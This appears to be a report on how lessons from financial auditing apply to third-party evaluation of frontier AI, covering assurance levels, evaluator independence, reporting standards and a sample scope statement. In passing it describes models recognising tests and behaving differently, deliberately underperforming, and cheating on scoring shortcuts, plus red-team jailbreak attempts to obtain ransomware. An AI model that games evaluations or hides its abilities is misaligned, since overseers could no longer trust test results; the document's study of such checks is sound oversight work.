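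AI systems also change much faster than accounts. An audit opinion covers a company's position on a stated date, such as 31 December, and readers know that next year's accounts will be different. Readers of an AI report usually want to know about the model they are using today. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding come with explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

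Unlike stock in a warehouse, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Auditors face a similar problem with dishonest staff, who prepare for inspections, so they must make some of their procedures unpredictable, for example by turning up unannounced. Surprise works less well on a model that recognises the kind of situation it is in, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to in Apollo's tests. An evaluator would also have to make the test hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

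METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic is the hardest case to classify. The public text omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. In auditing terms this isn't a scope limitation, because METR saw the evidence. Auditors keep nearly all their working papers confidential and still give clean opinions. Readers accept this partly because auditors need a licence, can be sued, and in many countries face inspectors who read the working papers. Nobody inspects METR's files in this way, so its readers lose more from a redaction than an audit's readers lose from confidential working papers.

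One rule from the auditing standard ISAE 3000 would be easy to apply to AI audits. Before accepting a job, practitioners consider why the client wants to exclude some things from the examination and whether the client might use their name to vouch for more than they examined. ORCAA could have asked both questions before HireVue announced the audit and the end of its facial analysis in a single press release.

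### The expectation gap

Careful wording has not stopped readers from expecting too much of audits. In his 1974 article *The Expectation Gap: The Accountant's Legal Waterloo?*, Carl Liggio used the term "expectation gap" for the difference between the performance accountants expected of themselves and the performance users of accounts expected of them.

Brenda Porter's *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993) argued that this definition was too narrow because it assumed that auditors did what they were supposed to do. Porter compared what society expects of auditors with what they seem to deliver, and divided the difference into three parts. The shares below come from Porter's survey in New Zealand, and the AI examples were added for this report.

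| Part of the gap | Share | Example from AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable expectations: nobody could do what the public wants | 34% | A reader wants a two-week test to prove that a model is safe |
| Deficient standards: auditors could reasonably do it, but no rule requires it | 50% | No rule makes a company publish the scope of an outside test |
| Deficient performance: a rule requires it, but auditors seem to do it badly | 16% | An evaluator signs a checklist without making the checks |

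The shares depend on which possible duties Porter asked people about, and there is no reason to expect the same shares for AI. Dividing the gap into parts is still useful because each part needs a different remedy. Clearer wording mainly addresses unreasonable expectations, so if Porter's shares did apply to AI, a perfectly worded report would still leave about two-thirds of the gap.

The evidence that wording helps is mixed even for that part. In 1991 Hatherly, Innes and Brown gave MBA students either a short audit report or an expanded one. The expanded report changed their views on points it explained, but also improved their views on points it did not mention. In Australia, Monroe and Woodliff (1994) found that a longer report removed some differences between auditors' and users' beliefs and created others. Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012) tested the international report format on German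 auditors, financial analysts and students, and found that explaining the auditor's responsibilities did not narrow the gap compared with giving the opinion alone.

These experiments concerned standard text that is nearly identical in every audit report and that experienced readers learn to skip. A statement that nobody tested stolen accounts is specific to one evaluation, so it might get more attention. But the result for the MBA students suggests a risk that a long, candid section on limitations will make readers trust the whole report more, including its least reliable parts.

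Standards for AI reports are mostly meant to address the middle row of the table. After its Frontier Risk Report, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues extended the idea of limited and reasonable assurance into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels require more access and time, and the auditor relies less on the company's claims.

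| Level | Time | Main access | Confidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, filters on or off, a few internal documents | No glaring problems found | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
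| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Conclusions are highly likely to be true | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Conclusions hold even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

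The paper estimates, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither of the top two levels was feasible in January 2026, but the paper suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

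An assurance level describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. An auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A customer therefore could not judge safety from the label "AAL-3 audited" without also knowing the conclusion.

The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 uses the negative form of limited assurance. In the sample, the auditors "found no evidence" after a three-week evaluation through the API that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The conclusion includes the length of the evaluation and the type of access, but not the version, the safeguards, the attempts or the date, so an evaluator who copied it would leave out most of what a reader needs.

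AAL-1 is also weaker than an accountant might expect from its name. At this level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, whereas in a financial audit, written statements from management are never sufficient evidence on their own. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit. They include AAL-1 because it still provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

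Assessments don't always fit a single level. METR's acceleration assessment took eleven weeks and included interviews and internal records, which is typical of AAL-2. But METR did not test the unreleased models, and even AAL-1 includes testing. A single label would either overstate what METR knew about the models or understate what it knew about the company. An evaluator could avoid this by giving separate levels for the system and the organisation.

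Brundage now leads AVERI, an organisation that promotes frontier AI auditing. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an AVERI pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts protects the test as well as the evaluator, because a company that knew them could train on them. The paper also reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. That goes further than California's law, which lets a developer report that no outsider took part. How much readers learn from the summaries will depend on whether auditors must include their scope and level of assurance.

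### AEF-1 and its critics

The assurance levels describe how far to trust an audit. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The Forum's members are themselves evaluators, and according to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs it. METR's staff also contributed to AEF-1, according to METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025).

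*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. The evaluator needs at least open-ended query access and ideally access to the model's internals, as well as enough computing power to explore and repeat tests and enough time to be thorough. It must also control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. The company that provides the system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The paper ends by turning these conditions into a checklist of questions, which METR has answered in its own reports.

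The checklist helps readers see omissions. They learn more from a blank or a "no" next to "sufficient time" than from a general statement that testing has limits. However, the evaluator fills in the checklist and judges what counts as sufficient.

Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have access, and does not cover who can get access or whether they can keep it. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. In a joint exercise by government institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Reports could meet every condition in AEF-1 even if only the same few organisations were able to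 write them.

The sharpest criticism concerns conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's twelve members share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another member, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties make one member's endorsement of another less reassuring, because evaluators with the same background may share blind spots, but the ties do not show that any finding was wrong.

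People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman replied on 3 December with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which lists gaps in the standard.

| Gap, according to Bak-Coleman | Example | Stricter practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The employment question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation | A METR evaluator who had discussed a job with Anthropic could still answer "no" | The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant |
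| A competitor of the tested company may control the evaluator | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, though there is no evidence of control | US heart associations bar experts with ties to a competing product from voting on related advice |
| The evaluator may hope for future access | Any evaluator that wants to return | None given here |

Bak-Coleman also objects that the rules are too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, and that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

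The criticism of the employment question is right about the wording, which would be easy to fix by making the question cover a period of several years and adding one about job offers. But METR did disclose the job discussions, though not in its answer to that question. AEF-1 also generally requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would read that as covering a job offer. The specific questions matter most for a less conscientious evaluator, who could answer all of them truthfully and omit the offer. Bak-Coleman's other cases include a former OpenAI employee who worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist had no entry for that person's earlier job.

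AEF-1 would require disclosure of Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, if Anthropic still holds one. Disclosure is probably enough for a small investment but not for a controlling one, so it is a defect that AEF-1 does not bar competitors from controlling an evaluator.

A longer form cannot remove evaluators' hope of future access. They can disclose that hope, but nearly all of them would have to, so the disclosure would not help readers distinguish between evaluators.

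The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators in September, before these posts. In it, the Forum asks for more than AEF-1 requires on some points. It wants companies to embed several evaluation organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. Disagreement between evaluators would give readers some evidence of how much a result depends on who produced it, provided the evaluators don't all come from the same circle.

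### STREAM and the model reports

STREAM addresses the report rather than the evaluator. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and describe it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Version 1 covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, but not red teaming or studies of how much a model helps people. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

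| Category | Examples of what the report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | The number of questions, how the graders worked, and how well they agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version, the safeguards switched on, and the techniques used |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, and the number of runs |
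| Baseline | How human experts scored, who they were, and how their test differed |
| Interpretation | What would disprove the conclusion, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

If a detail would help an attacker, the company can leave it out of the public report, show it to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is stricter than an ordinary redaction, which may leave readers with only the company's word.

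*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. No report met any of the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of what would disprove its conclusions.

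Those totals combine the best parts of every report. The record for single tests was weaker.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

The reports came out before the standard did, so the companies had not broken any promise. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. They picked some of the most detailed reports available, so a typical report from that spring was probably worse. The study does not cover later reports.

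Two examples in the study show why the missing details matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made its scores look like steady progress. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. In the o3 report, OpenAI used an easier version of a virology test, with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, which asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

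STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a company could meet all its criteria with a poor test. But the company would have to describe the test well enough for others to notice that it was poor.

Poor documentation extends well beyond biology. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers can seldom compare two measurements. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.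 The results come mostly from ordinary benchmarks in public databases, and automatic collection may miss details that appear elsewhere. Even so, the outsiders' low figure suggests that independence alone does not produce a well-documented report.

### OpenAI's May 2026 recommendations

OpenAI's playbook covers agents, which STREAM's benchmark criteria fit less well. Its six items are the claim, the content of the evaluation, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. The system description should include the reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. The budget should include turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time, cost and, where it applies, the expected cost per success.

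The checks on validity are the most distinctive part. OpenAI names five hazards that can make a score misleading.

| Hazard | Usual effect on the score | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating through a shortcut in the task or scoring | Too high | Review successful runs, and report how the score changes without the cheating |
| Answers that the model saw in training or found online | Too high | Use private or newly written tasks |
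| Refusals | Too low | State how many samples they affected |
| Faulty tasks | Usually too low | Check for missing files, wrong answers and unfair scoring |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Read the reasoning and look for signs that the model suspected a test |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows the value of such checks. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. Readers who know both numbers can see how much the result depends on whether those successes count.

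OpenAI also recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if it was still rising when the budget ran out. It asks them to run its models in Codex, its coding agent, at least as a baseline, because customers are likely to use them that way. This is sensible for capability tests, but a company that supplies the harness and the elicitation advice has some influence over the result, even if it only means to help.

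Besides the date, the list omits who paid, what access the evaluator requested but did not get, and what the company could remove from the report. OpenAI also makes its items subject to security and confidentiality concerns, and does not require a third party to confirm what is missing. The recommendations mostly concern evaluators' obligations to their readers, while AEF-1 covers companies' obligations to evaluators.

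### A worked scope statement

No single document covers everything, but the documents complement each other fairly well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a government best-practice guide, is also limited because it applies only to automated evaluations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on a Canadian government website, adds that evaluators should explain why they made a test and which contexts its results cover.

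| What the statement should include | Main source |
|---|---|
| The claim, and what would disprove it | OpenAI and STREAM |
| The exact version and the safeguards switched on | OpenAI and STREAM |
| The budget and elicitation methods | OpenAI |
| Uncertainty | STREAM |
| Checks on validity | OpenAI |
| Payment and conflicts of interest | AEF-1 |
| The degree of confidence, and when the finding lapses | Brundage and colleagues |

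STREAM's criteria are for biology and chemistry, but McCaslin and colleagues expect them to extend easily to cybersecurity. A short statement can't hold the sample questions, the grading rules or the full AEF-1 checklist, so the underlying report would have to include them.

Suppose that a new team tests Heron 2 over 20 working days, with a version whose safeguards it can switch off. Its statement could appear at the top of the report and, unchanged, in the company's system card:

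> We tested the claim that Heron 2's safeguards stop untrained attackers from obtaining ransomware. One working program would refute it. From 13 July to 7 August 2026, four experts made 3,000 attempts of up to 50 messages each, using published and new jailbreaks. They tested the 6 July version through the API with all safeguards on. No attempt succeeded, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.1% if the attempts were independent. With safeguards off, the model wrote working ransomware in 14 of 20 runs, so the attempts did not fail because the model was unable to write it. We did not test stolen accounts, hidden instructions or later versions. The developer paid us a fixed fee, which is our only tie to it, and redacted nothing. We give the claim limited assurance (AAL-1), which lapses if the model or safeguards change.
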